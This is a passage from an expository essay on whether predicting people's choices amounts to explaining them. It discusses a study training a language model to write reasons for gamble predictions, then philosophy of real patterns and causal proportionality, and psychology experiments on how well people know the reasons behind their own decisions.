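| 90% chance of $10, 10% chance of $160 | $25.00 | A | B | A |

A program trained on many choices by all three people could predict every entry in the table without explaining why the columns differ. A psychologist who knew that Cara was avoiding large losses could also guess that she buys travel insurance, which the program could not do unless its data included insurance.

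### A model that writes out its reasons

Zhu and colleagues tried to get both accurate predictions and reasons from one fairly small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained on about 13,000 of the gambling problems. For each problem, the model wrote 12 answers, each with some reasoning followed by a prediction of what share of people would choose each option. A prediction earned one point minus its distance from the true share, so predicting that 60 per cent of people would choose B when 71 per cent did would earn 0.89 points. The training made the model more likely to write answers like those that had scored above the average of the 12, without telling it which reasons were correct.

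On 1,462 new problems, the model's average squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148, which means its typical error fell from 26 percentage points to 12. The researchers also trained the same model to predict without reasoning in two ways, one of them borrowed from Centaur. These versions had errors of 0.0144 and 0.0155, not significantly different from the error with reasoning, so writing out reasons neither helped nor harmed the predictions. It did harm the predictions of a smaller language model, whose error was 0.0526 with reasons and about 0.016 without. The smaller model didn't calculate the average pay-outs in its reasoning, which probably made the reasoning less useful.

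The larger model's reasoning was mostly about average pay-outs and people's dislike of risk. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that psychologists should focus more on rational accounts of choice and less on lists of biases. That conclusion seems hasty, because average pay-outs may appear so often in the reasoning because they help predict what a crowd will do, even if few people in it calculate them.

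To test whether the reasoning affected the predictions, the researchers gave the trained model's reasoning to the original, untrained model and asked it to finish the answer. Its error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212. When they gave the trained model the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695. The predictions therefore depended heavily on the text that came before them. But the researchers removed only the final formatted answer, and the reasoning often arrived at a prediction before that point, so the text may have helped the untrained model partly by stating the answer.

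The researchers also asked the two versions that predicted without reasons to write some reasoning, which they then gave to the untrained model. The reasoning didn't help it predict at all, and the errors were 0.0785 and 0.0728. So a model can predict people's choices well but, when asked for reasons, give ones that don't help predict those choices.

### Three different claims

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers conflate three claims about language models. The first is that a model predicts what people choose, which its accuracy on new choices is enough to support. The second is that it writes plausible rationales, which readers can judge. The third is that it explains decisions, meaning that its account matches what produced or shaped them. According to Wang, accuracy and plausibility together are not enough to support the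 third claim, since a program could predict a choice correctly and then attach a persuasive story to it.

The study by Zhu and colleagues provides evidence about both prediction and plausibility. The low error on new problems supports the claim about prediction. To test plausibility, the researchers asked 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, to compare the reasoning of the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. The volunteers judged the trained model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Wang considers reasoning that improves predictions to be stronger evidence than either, but still not enough, because text that determines the model's prediction may not describe how people made their choices.

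Wang sets four requirements for claiming that a model explains decisions. Researchers must specify what the explanation is supposed to be right about, such as a preference, a rule or what people paid attention to. They must show that a system that only predicts or produces plausible stories would have failed the same test. They must use evidence suited to what they claim to have identified. And they must limit their conclusion to the tasks and people they tested.

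Suppose a model writes that people refuse a gamble because they are loss-averse, which means that losing a sum bothers them more than winning it pleases them. They might instead dislike risk in general. Say Ravi has $20 and refuses a coin toss that would win him $12 or lose him $10, leaving him with $32 or $10. On another day, a researcher could offer him either a gift of $20 or a coin toss for a gift of $32 or $10. The final amounts are the same, but nothing counts as a loss, provided that he doesn't already think of the $20 as his. If he refuses the toss again, he may simply dislike risk. If he accepts it, loss aversion is a better explanation. A program that writes "loss aversion" whenever someone refuses a gamble would not have predicted the change. Even a clear result would support only a claim about people like Ravi facing small gambles.

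Wang also suggests a test with artificial choosers whose rule the researchers know. Zhu and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced the human choices with invented ones that depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had. If A had one outcome and B had two, two thirds of the imaginary people chose A. After training, the model's predictions scored about 0.97 out of 1. Simplicity and complexity appeared more often in its reasoning than before, and a dislike of complexity rose from about 16th to about 6th among the psychological effects mentioned there. Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the reasoning adapts to the data.

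The model's reasoning does adapt, but even when its predictions were almost perfect, it mentioned about five irrelevant effects more often than the only one that mattered. The researchers suggest this was partly because the model was still instructed to reason as an expert on human behaviour. Another language model labelled the reasoning, and it may also have labelled some mentions of simplicity as something else. Still, if we had relied on this reasoning to find out why the imaginary people chose as they did, we would probably have been wrong.

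Wang's requirements apply just as well to ordinary explanations. Nadia's flatmate may predict that she will go to the shop when she wants milk, and be right nine times out of ten. A neighbour who has only noticed that she goes out most evenings at seven might predict her trips equally well. To show that wanting milk explains the trips, the flatmate would have to check whether Nadia stays in when she already has milk.

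Some scientists think prediction should come first. On this view, which Wang discusses as an objection, predicting behaviour is itself a central scientific achievement, and an accurate model that nobody understands may be more useful than a theory that is easy to understand but often wrong. Wang accepts this as long as nobody calls the prediction an explanation. The view has considerable merit, because plausible theories that fit old data often fail on new data, and testing them on new choices is one of the few ways to detect this.

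Prediction alone serves some purposes better than others. A clinic deciding how many extra patients to book next week needs only an accurate prediction of how many will miss their appointments. If it wants to reduce missed appointments, it would help to know whether patients forget or can't afford the bus fare. A program trained on past records might predict absences very well without distinguishing the two, because nobody in those records received a reminder or a free ticket. The clinic could try reminders and free tickets and count who turns up, but it would need some idea of why patients stay away to know that these were worth trying.

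## When a coarser explanation is the better one

Suppose the clinic finds that some patients miss appointments because they can't afford the bus fare. This explanation leaves out what happened in the patients' brains that morning, but the clinic doesn't need to know that to hand out free tickets. A critic could still call the explanation a rough substitute for a better one that nobody has time to work out. Dennett answered such critics by asking what it takes for a pattern to be real. Other philosophers have asked which features of a cause made a difference to its effect, and their answer sets a clearer limit on what an explanation may leave out.

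### Patterns and short descriptions

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. A computer printed them all by the same rule, ten black dots then ten white ones, repeated, which produces five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. It changed very few in one picture, a quarter in another, and so many in a third that the bars disappeared.

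To send a friend an exact copy of one of these pictures, you can always list the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. But if only nine dots break the rule, it is much shorter to send the rule and the positions of the exceptions. Each position takes ten bits, so the exceptions take 90 bits and the rule perhaps a few dozen more. If a quarter of the dots break the rule, listing their positions would take over 2,000 bits, though a more efficient code would take about 730. If each dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it, the picture is random and the rule saves nothing.

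Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's idea that a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. He concludes that data contain a pattern if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If someone converted the dots into a string of digits, we would probably not notice the bars, but the pattern would still be there. Giving a picture a short name doesn't create a pattern, because a system with a different name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names about 900 bits long.

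If your friend needs only a rough copy of the picture, you can send the rule and leave out the exceptions. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses the simple rule and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has found a more complicated pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose that Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time, Brown is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and both bet £1 at even odds. On average, Jones gains 50p a bet and Brown gains 90p. But if Jones needs ten seconds to work out each bet and Brown needs two minutes, Jones makes £180 an hour and Brown makes £27. Brown's method would be better if they could bet only once an hour, or if one mistake could ruin them.

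Dennett's most extreme example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that the mathematician John Conway devised. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours "on" stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Anyone who applies this rule carefully can predict the whole grid perfectly. In principle, someone could build a chess computer out of these cells, although it might need trillions. An observer who recognised it as a chess computer could work out its most likely move in his head, but to get the same answer from the rule, he would have to calculate the state of every cell over a few hundred thousand ticks.

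The observer's prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play a poor move or stray cells might break part of the machine. He accepts this risk even though he knows the "physics" of the grid completely. Dennett thinks we save as much effort in ordinary life. You can easily predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to try by tracing the light to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

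### Two accounts of Ella

Dennett draws a more disputable conclusion from the fact that people can tolerate different errors. Suppose Jones and Brown now predict Ella's behaviour from the beliefs and desires they attribute to her. They agree about most of these but not all. When their predictions differ, sometimes one man is right and sometimes the other, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would help him improve. They may disagree about whether she will order steak or lobster, or about something as serious as whether she will kill herself.

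Dennett thinks that both Jones and Brown may have found real patterns, and that there may be no further fact about which beliefs Ella really has. Davidson, by contrast, compares two equally good accounts of a person's mind to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. A reading of 32 degrees Fahrenheit never conflicts with a reading of 0 degrees Celsius, but Jones and Brown sometimes make opposite predictions. Dennett still thinks an account of Ella is wrong if its defender has to keep inventing strange beliefs to save it, such as a belief that the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil.

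Even if the two accounts predicted Ella's actual behaviour equally well, that would not establish Dennett's conclusion. They may imply different things about situations she has never been in, and someone could test them by putting her in one. Dennett has to suppose that the accounts would tie on all such tests too. That is possible, but he gives no real example, so we can't tell how often it happens. A tie would also be little use to someone who wants to know why Ella did one particular thing, since the two accounts might give conflicting reasons for it.

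### A phone call and a rolling rock

Dennett argued in *True Believers* that someone who knew all the physics but nothing about beliefs and desires would miss something. He imagined a Martian who can calculate how every particle will move. The Martian and a human watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says the caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating, among much else, how the driver will brake to avoid a collision five miles away. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian because the human made none of these calculations.

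When a coarse prediction succeeds, this is evidence that many details did not matter, but we need something else to show that the pattern is intentional. Suppose a rock starts rolling down a rugged slope. The human sees nothing on the slope that could stop it and predicts that it will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every bounce, so he should again wonder how the human managed without those calculations, even though the rock has no beliefs or desires.

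Bennett argues that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires can be better than explaining it by chemistry when it lets us group together behaviour that chemistry would leave scattered, and make predictions such as "It will go after that rabbit somehow". He is answering his own objection that we should always prefer chemical explanations, because they rest on principles that "go wider and deeper" than any about beliefs and desires, and could in theory be more precise. Two other possible replies are that we often don't know the chemistry, and that we may describe an animal however we like.

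He thinks we should attribute beliefs and desires only when they unite behaviour that nothing simpler would unite. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That sentence already covers all the behaviour, so we needn't add that the creature wants food. A thermostat fails the condition for the same reason, and so does the rock, since gravity and the shape of the slope explain its path. The rock will stop if someone puts a wall in front of it, but the man on the telephone will try another shop if the first is shut and take another road if the usual one is blocked.

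Bennett still accepts that each piece of behaviour, taken by itself, has a deeper chemical explanation that is preferable, other things being equal. He may concede too much, because an explanation of even a single act can be too detailed.

### The level at which a cause makes a difference

A short description may pick out a real pattern without explaining anything. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses the sound a coin makes when it hits the floor. We could predict the sound quite well from the coin's value, but the coin's size and shape cause it. If the government changed the value and left the metal alone, the coin would sound the same.

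Dennett suggests a way to test whether reasons are causes. An English sign offering a free lunch might attract a larger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people would understand it. Changing what people can learn from the sign affects the size of the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface, so their beliefs about lunch seem to be among the causes of their behaviour.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used a wooden peg to argue that a coarser description can give a better explanation. Suppose a square peg nearly an inch wide won't go through a round hole an inch across. A physicist could in principle describe every particle in the peg and the board and deduce that the peg won't go through. The philosopher Lugg quotes Putnam as accepting that we can deduce the rigidity of the peg and board from their structure. But almost all of the detail about the particles is irrelevant.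 A steel peg of the same shape would also have stuck, while a thinner one made of the same wood would have gone through. The shapes and the rigidity explain what happened and show what we would have to change.

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo made a similar point with a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck at red targets and no others. Someone shows her a scarlet target and she pecks. Yablo argues that she pecked because it was red. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at other shades of red, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a green target. Philosophers call a cause *proportional* to its effect when its description includes enough to account for the effect and nothing more.

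Yablo thought it was false that the scarlet colour caused the peck. The philosopher James Woodward disagrees in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021). He calls his approach *interventionist* because it treats a causal claim as a claim about what would happen to the effect if someone intervened to change the cause. Such a claim can falsely imply that the effect depends on something, as when we say that Sophie will peck at any coloured target. It can also leave out a way in which the effect does depend on the cause. Someone who cites only the scarlet colour says something true but leaves out that other shades of red would have worked.

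Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree partly because of an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. They describe a quantity *Y* that equals 6 when another quantity, *X*, is either 3 or 22. If *X* is 3, that surely causes *Y* to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect. Woodward knew of only one series of experiments that tested whether considerations of this kind affect people's causal judgements. In those experiments, published by Lien and Cheng in 2000, such considerations had a strong influence.

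Nadia's trip to the shop resembles Sophie's peck. When she wanted milk, her brain was in some exact state, but it could have been in many slightly different ones. If a few thousand of her neurons had fired a little later, she would still have wanted milk, believed that the shop sold it, and gone. Explaining her trip by the exact state of her brain therefore leaves out that the other states would also have sent her to the shop. Explaining it by her desire for milk and her belief about the shop makes this clear, and also implies that she would probably have stayed at home if a neighbour had brought her a carton.

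Sometimes a detail of the brain does matter. Suppose Omar, who is 62 and has never gambled, begins taking a new drug for Parkinson's disease, and a month later he starts betting on horses every day. Some of these drugs, which imitate the brain chemical dopamine, can cause compulsive gambling. Omar says he bets because he enjoys winning and has a good eye for horses. This may be true, and it may explain why he backs one horse rather than another. But he has always enjoyed winning and thought he had a good eye for horses, and without the drug he would not be betting at all.

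Even if the drug makes Omar want to bet, his desire is still a reasonable explanation of why he went to the bookmaker this morning. But it does not explain why he began to gamble in his sixties, which his doctor needs to know to decide whether to change the dose.

Proportionality gives us less reason to prefer intentional explanations than it may seem. Instead of citing one exact brain state, a neuroscientist could in principle give a complete rule connecting every possible state of Nadia's brain to what she would do. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* reports that Woodward accepts this point about complete physical explanations, but notes that we never have them in practice. His argument therefore favours explaining Nadia's behaviour by her reasons over citing a single brain state, but not over giving the complete rule. Even with that rule, we might want a short way to say which brain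 states would send her to the shop, and the best available might be "those in which she wants milk and thinks the shop has some".

### If the brain does all the work

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that if the brain is enough to produce an act, the mind plays no part in causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of someone who sprains an ankle and, because of the pain, opens the freezer to look for an ice pack. Her arm moves because her muscles contract, and events in her brain are enough to make them contract. If the pain is separate from those events, it seems to contribute nothing to the movement. The pain and the brain events could each be a sufficient cause, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at the same instant, but it would be strange if every act involved such a coincidence.

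Yablo replied that a mental state is related to a brain state much as red is related to scarlet. The target's being scarlet was enough to make Sophie peck, but that doesn't mean its being red made no difference. The two colours don't compete as causes, because being scarlet is one way of being red. If having a certain brain state is one way of being in pain, the pain and the brain state don't compete either.

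Some philosophers go further and say that the brain state was too specific to be a cause of the act at all, so it does not compete with the pain. This is a much weaker reply. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, even though another poison would also have killed him. If we rejected every cause that was more specific than it had to be, we would have to deny that the hemlock killed him. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, concludes that defenders of mental causes should not rely on proportionality to answer Kim's argument. Kim could also restate the argument by saying that the exact brain state was still enough to move the arm, even if it was not what made the difference, and asking what the pain contributed.

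Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended coarser explanations while accepting that the physical cause alone produces the effect. In one of their examples, water is heated in a sealed flask until a particular group of molecules strikes the glass hard enough to crack it. At that temperature, some molecules or other were practically certain to hit the glass hard enough, although the temperature itself doesn't strike anything. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation by the temperature a *program explanation*, because a computer program likewise ensures that suitable physical events will happen in the machine without being one of those events. An explanation that cites the molecules is a *process explanation*.

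On this view, Nadia's want and belief explain her trip because they ensured, or at least made it very likely, that her brain would be in some state that would send her to the shop. They need not have given her muscles an extra push. The program explanation also includes information the process explanation lacks. If those particular molecules had missed the glass, others would have cracked it soon afterwards, and if Nadia's brain had been in a slightly different state, she would still have gone out for milk.

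Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, argues that the two kinds of explanation are basically alike but explain slightly different things. The temperature explains why the flask cracked rather than staying whole, and the molecules explain why it cracked at that exact moment and place. Similarly, Nadia's desire explains why she went to the shop instead of staying at home, while signals in her nerves may explain why she stepped off with her left foot at 7:04.

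If Ylikoski is right, Bennett did not need to concede that chemistry better explains each piece of behaviour taken by itself. Chemistry may better explain exactly how an animal moved, but its hunger may better explain why it went after the rabbit at all. This shows that we can have good reason to cite mental states in an explanation even if they don't themselves cause anything. Whether they do is still unsettled, and Kim could still object that on Jackson and Pettit's account they don't.

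### How much to leave out

In his 2008 book *Depth*, the philosopher Michael Strevens gave a procedure for deciding how much detail an explanation needs. We start with a full account of the causes of the event. We then remove details and make the remaining ones more general, as far as we can while what is left is still enough to produce the event.

Suppose a red cricket ball hits a window at 22 metres a second on a Tuesday, and the window breaks. We can explain the break without mentioning the colour or the day. If any speed above 12 metres a second would have broken the glass, we can also replace "22 metres a second" with "more than 12". But we can't leave out the speed altogether, because a ball resting against the window would not have broken it. The same procedure lets us drop the exact timing of Nadia's neurons from an explanation of her trip, but not her belief that the shop has milk.

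Without some limit, this procedure would make explanations too general. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, supposes that Sophie also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates part of her brain. We could then say that she pecked because one of these things happened or because she saw a red target. This explanation is more general than "because she saw a red target" and still cites a condition that guarantees a peck, but it is clearly worse.

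Strevens excludes such cases by requiring the different possibilities to produce the effect through similar processes. A tickle and a red target lead to a peck in very different ways, so we can't group them. But this may exclude too much. Mary and the two robots from the first section act on the same beliefs and desires, although Sally's internal processes are quite unlike Mary's. If the processes must be physically similar, we can't give one explanation that covers both Mary and Sally. If acting on the same reasons is enough, Strevens has to assume that reasons are a good way to group physically different processes, which is part of what a critic of intentional explanation would deny.

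Franklin-Hall's main criticism of Woodward is that his theory doesn't sufficiently restrict which alternatives we compare, even though whether an explanation is proportional depends on them. Suppose an experimenter uses only scarlet and cyan targets. Sophie pecks at every scarlet target and no cyan one, so "scarlet rather than cyan" fits her behaviour perfectly. "Red" becomes the better explanation only when we add crimson or another shade of red to the alternatives. If we can choose the alternatives freely, we can make almost any level of description look best.

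Woodward answers that scientists already have good principles for choosing what to compare. For example, they treat two causes separately if they can change one without changing the other and the two affect the outcome by different routes. This explains why we should not lump food together with red targets, but it does not by itself explain why the experimenter should have included crimson.

In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall proposes a different standard, on which the best explanation balances leaving out detail against citing causes that would have produced the event under a wide range of conditions. This is similar to Jones's defence of his simple betting rule, and it raises the same difficulty of deciding how much extra accuracy is worth the added detail.

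Franklin-Hall seems right that facts about causes alone don't determine which alternatives an explanation should consider. But the question we ask often narrows them down. Omar's doctor wants to know what would happen if he changed Omar's dose, so an explanation that never considers a lower dose doesn't help him. Once the doctor has specified the alternatives, whether Omar would have gambled under each one doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion. Anyone who explains an act by reasons can likewise say which details they assume could have been different.

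Woodward's standard is also hard to reconcile with the errors that Dennett allows. David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo discuss a related tension in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, on The Brains Blog. They think people use lossy compression to represent causes, discarding some information to save effort. Woodward's account seems to advise against this. Suppose Sophie pecks at 99 per cent of bright red targets but only 90 per cent of dark red ones. "She pecks at red" leaves out a real difference, although it will rarely mislead anyone predicting what she will do. But if she fails to peck at a dark red target, the shade might explain why, while the rule can't.

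We therefore have to be stricter about explaining a particular act than about predicting many acts. A predictor may leave out a detail that occasionally matters if she allows for some mistakes. Someone explaining an act may leave out a detail only if changing it would not have changed the outcome. The manager from the first section might say that she turned an applicant down because she wanted someone who could do the job well. This leaves out countless facts about her brain, nearly all of which made no difference. It also leaves out her dislike of his accent. If she would have hired him had he spoken differently, her explanation is too coarse, even if it correctly predicts 19 of her next 20 decisions.

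## Whether people know the reasons they acted on

The manager who turned down the applicant may sincerely believe his accent did not affect her decision. If she is wrong, asking for her reasons won't reveal it, because she will give the same answer as a manager who cared only about experience. Philosophers have asked what it would mean for her to be wrong, and psychologists have studied how easily people make such mistakes.

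### A donor with two reasons

Davidson distinguished the reason a person acted on from her other reasons. As Speaks explains, he did so to answer the view that explaining an act by a reason just means justifying it, that is, showing that it was reasonable given what the agent believed and wanted.

Suppose Helen gives £1,000 to a hospice every March, and tax relief on the gift cuts her tax bill by £400. She cares about the hospice, which looked after her father. She also hates paying tax so much that she would rather see £1,000 go to any charity than £400 go to the government. Either reason would justify the gift, but she may give only because of the hospice, with the tax relief welcome but playing no part. Her hatred of tax would then justify the gift without explaining it. On Davidson's view, only her concern for the hospice would have caused the gift.

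In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that Sehon and other defenders of non-causal accounts have found other ways to explain this difference, but still agrees with Davidson that reasons are causes. Capraru argues that people often do what they have reason to do, which is easy to explain if their reasons cause their acts but would otherwise be a staggering coincidence. This argument supports the general claim that reasons cause acts, but it doesn't help us find out which of Helen's reasons caused her gift.

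Someone who thinks Helen gives for the sake of the hospice will predict a gift of £1,000 next March, and so will someone who thinks she gives to avoid tax. After 20 years, both would have a perfect record and the same score on any measure. As with the chess computer's knight move, we need a case in which the two reasons would lead her to act differently. The table shows what she would do if the government abolished the tax relief, or if the hospice closed and the relief remained.

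| What moves Helen | The relief ends | The hospice closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the hospice | She keeps giving | She stops giving |
| Only the tax relief | She stops giving | She gives to another charity |
| Both together, but neither alone | She stops giving | She stops giving |
| Either, since each is enough alone | She keeps giving | She gives to another charity |

If the relief ends and Helen keeps giving, we can conclude that she didn't need the relief, but not that it never influenced her. If she gives less, the relief still may not have been one of her reasons. Without it, a gift of £1,000 costs her £1,000 instead of £600, so she might cut the gift to £600 even if she had only ever cared about the hospice.

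The hardest case is when each reason alone was enough for her to give. Taking away either one would not have stopped her, so these tests can't show which one she acted on last March. There may still be an answer, since perhaps only one of them led her to fill in the form. Most people would ask her, because they would expect her to know why she decided to give.

### Stockings and job applicants

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people's explanations of their own behaviour are much less reliable than they seem. In their best-known study, they asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked whether position could have affected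 them, nearly all said no.

People also reported influences that had no effect. In another study, students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. A stranger could have guessed the same answer, though it may still be true.

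This suggests a test for *privileged access*, meaning information an agent has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. If people have privileged access to their reasons, they should explain their own judgements better than outsiders can. Nisbett and Wilson relied mainly on an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five things: whether the file said the applicant was very attractive, had superb academic qualifications, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her.

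The women then judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and said how much each of the five factors had influenced each judgement. The researchers worked out the actual influences by comparing the judgements of women who had read different versions. They also asked observers, who had seen only a brief description of each factor, to guess its influence.

For intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the actual influences, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other three judgements, the women's reports were almost useless, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did about equally badly. The reports and the guesses closely resembled each other on all four judgements. Nisbett and Wilson took this to mean that both groups were relying on the same common beliefs about what influences people.

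The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from these figures. The researchers compared group averages, so each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers, one for each thing they varied. Averages can also hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less by the same amount, and each woman reported her own reaction correctly. The average influence and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed that the coffee had no influence would match both averages but be wrong about every woman.

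Nisbett and Wilson admitted that the shoppers may have denied being influenced by position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. So even if all their results are correct, we can't use them to estimate how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life.

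### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden published an experiment in which the researchers could be sure that some of the reasons people gave were not the ones they had acted on. They showed each of 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the volunteer the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. Three times per volunteer, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

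The volunteers noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to only about a quarter. When they missed a swap, the volunteers explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. These explanations were about as detailed and confident as those of real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart by detail or confidence.

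The researchers called this *choice blindness*. A man who says he liked a woman's earrings can't be remembering why he chose a different woman who wore none. But the experiment shows only that people can invent a reason without realising it, not that they usually do. When the experimenter handed over the right photograph, the volunteer may have remembered his reason. The choices also mattered very little to the volunteers, whereas Helen would probably notice if her receipt named the wrong charity.

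### Asking about the right cause

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the interviewer in the stocking study asked about the wrong cause. The shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right. If a shopper compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair when it was no worse, she would end up with the one on the far right without considering its position, because the pairs were identical. She would then be right to say that she had chosen by quality and to deny that she had chosen by position. Newell and Shanks compare her to a woman who sees one flat a day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that woman.

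They distinguish a *proximal* cause, the information that triggers a decision at the moment of choice, from a *distal* cause, which explains how the person came to have that information. For example, someone may order spinach because she believes it is healthy, but have forgotten that she got this belief from her mother. She can still correctly state her reason for ordering it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics about self-knowledge have confused the causes of a process of deciding with the process itself.

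This reply explains why an honest shopper might not mention position, but it doesn't show that she knew how she had chosen. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one at a time and favoured the later ones. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that much of the evidence for unconscious influences depends on how well researchers measured what people could report, but think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence.

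Whether the shopper's answer is good enough also depends on what we want to know. "It was the best quality" may state the belief she acted on, even though the belief was false. But if someone had switched the pairs before she arrived, she would have said the same about a different pair. A shopkeeper who wants to sell a particular pair would need to know how position affects what shoppers choose.

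Someone can correctly report the proximal cause of a decision but leave out what led to it. Suppose an applicant's accent made a manager think he was unprofessional, and she turned him down for that reason. If she said "He seemed unprofessional", her explanation would be true, but it would leave out his accent, which is what he would most want to know about.

### Weights reported and weights revealed

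Newell and Shanks also point out that in several later studies people did better than observers at explaining their own responses. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this on a larger scale. They asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, each person reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with weights they had estimated from the choices.

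To see how choices can reveal weights, suppose that homes have only two features, size and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.3 for quiet, and home B scores 0.4 for size and 0.7 for quiet. If Priya gives size a weight of 0.2 and quiet a weight of 0.8, home A is worth

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

to her, and home B is worth 0.64, so she will choose B. If her weights are the other way round, A is worth 0.78 and B is worth 0.46, so she will choose A. One choice reveals little, but 100 choices between homes with different combinations of features allow a fairly good estimate. The method works for the same reason as abolishing Helen's tax relief, because it separates considerations that might otherwise recommend the same thing.

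People often use shortcuts when choosing between homes. Some look at only one feature, some give equal weight to every feature they care about, and some notice which home is better on each feature but not by how much. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of people weighed the features without any of these shortcuts. Earlier researchers had assumed that nobody used them, so they may have judged many accurate reports to be wrong.

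For homes, the average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80, and it was 0.86 when the researchers repeated the study with a new set of choices for each person. The average was only 0.57 for choices between real films, where people knew that they would have to watch the trailer for one of the films they chose. About half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report. Without these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

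Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. But the scientists were right that people would be less accurate about their shortcuts. Only 35 to 47 per cent of people correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing.

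The researchers tested for privileged access by showing each new observer all the choices that one person had made, and paying the observer for working out that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. This is a harder test than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers saw nobody's choices or judgements. The result is good evidence that people know something about how they chose that others can't easily work out from the choices.

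People could have that knowledge without looking inward. For example, a woman who has always hated traffic noise could report that it affected her choices without remembering anything about the 100 she made. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

The experiment may also have made self-knowledge unusually easy, because the researchers listed the features in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The manager has no table that lists accent and experience in separate rows. Morris and colleagues add that in choices about other people, we may prefer not to know about our biases or admit them.

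A student thesis by Farber (2026) reports a much less encouraging result for 471 people who each made 27 choices between foods with nine features. Only 12.9 per cent named the feature estimated to have mattered most in their choices, when about 11 per cent would have done so by guessing. But Morris and colleagues had found from simulations that measuring one person's weights accurately required a large number of choices, such as the 100 they used. With only 27, Farber may often have compared a correct report with a wrong estimate.

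### When people can report their reasons

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They argue that people can usually report what they paid attention to, if they are asked at the time or soon afterwards. When asked about something they never paid attention to, they have to infer the answer and may get it wrong. People choosing homes had to read about size and traffic, but the shoppers probably gave no thought to the order of the stockings.

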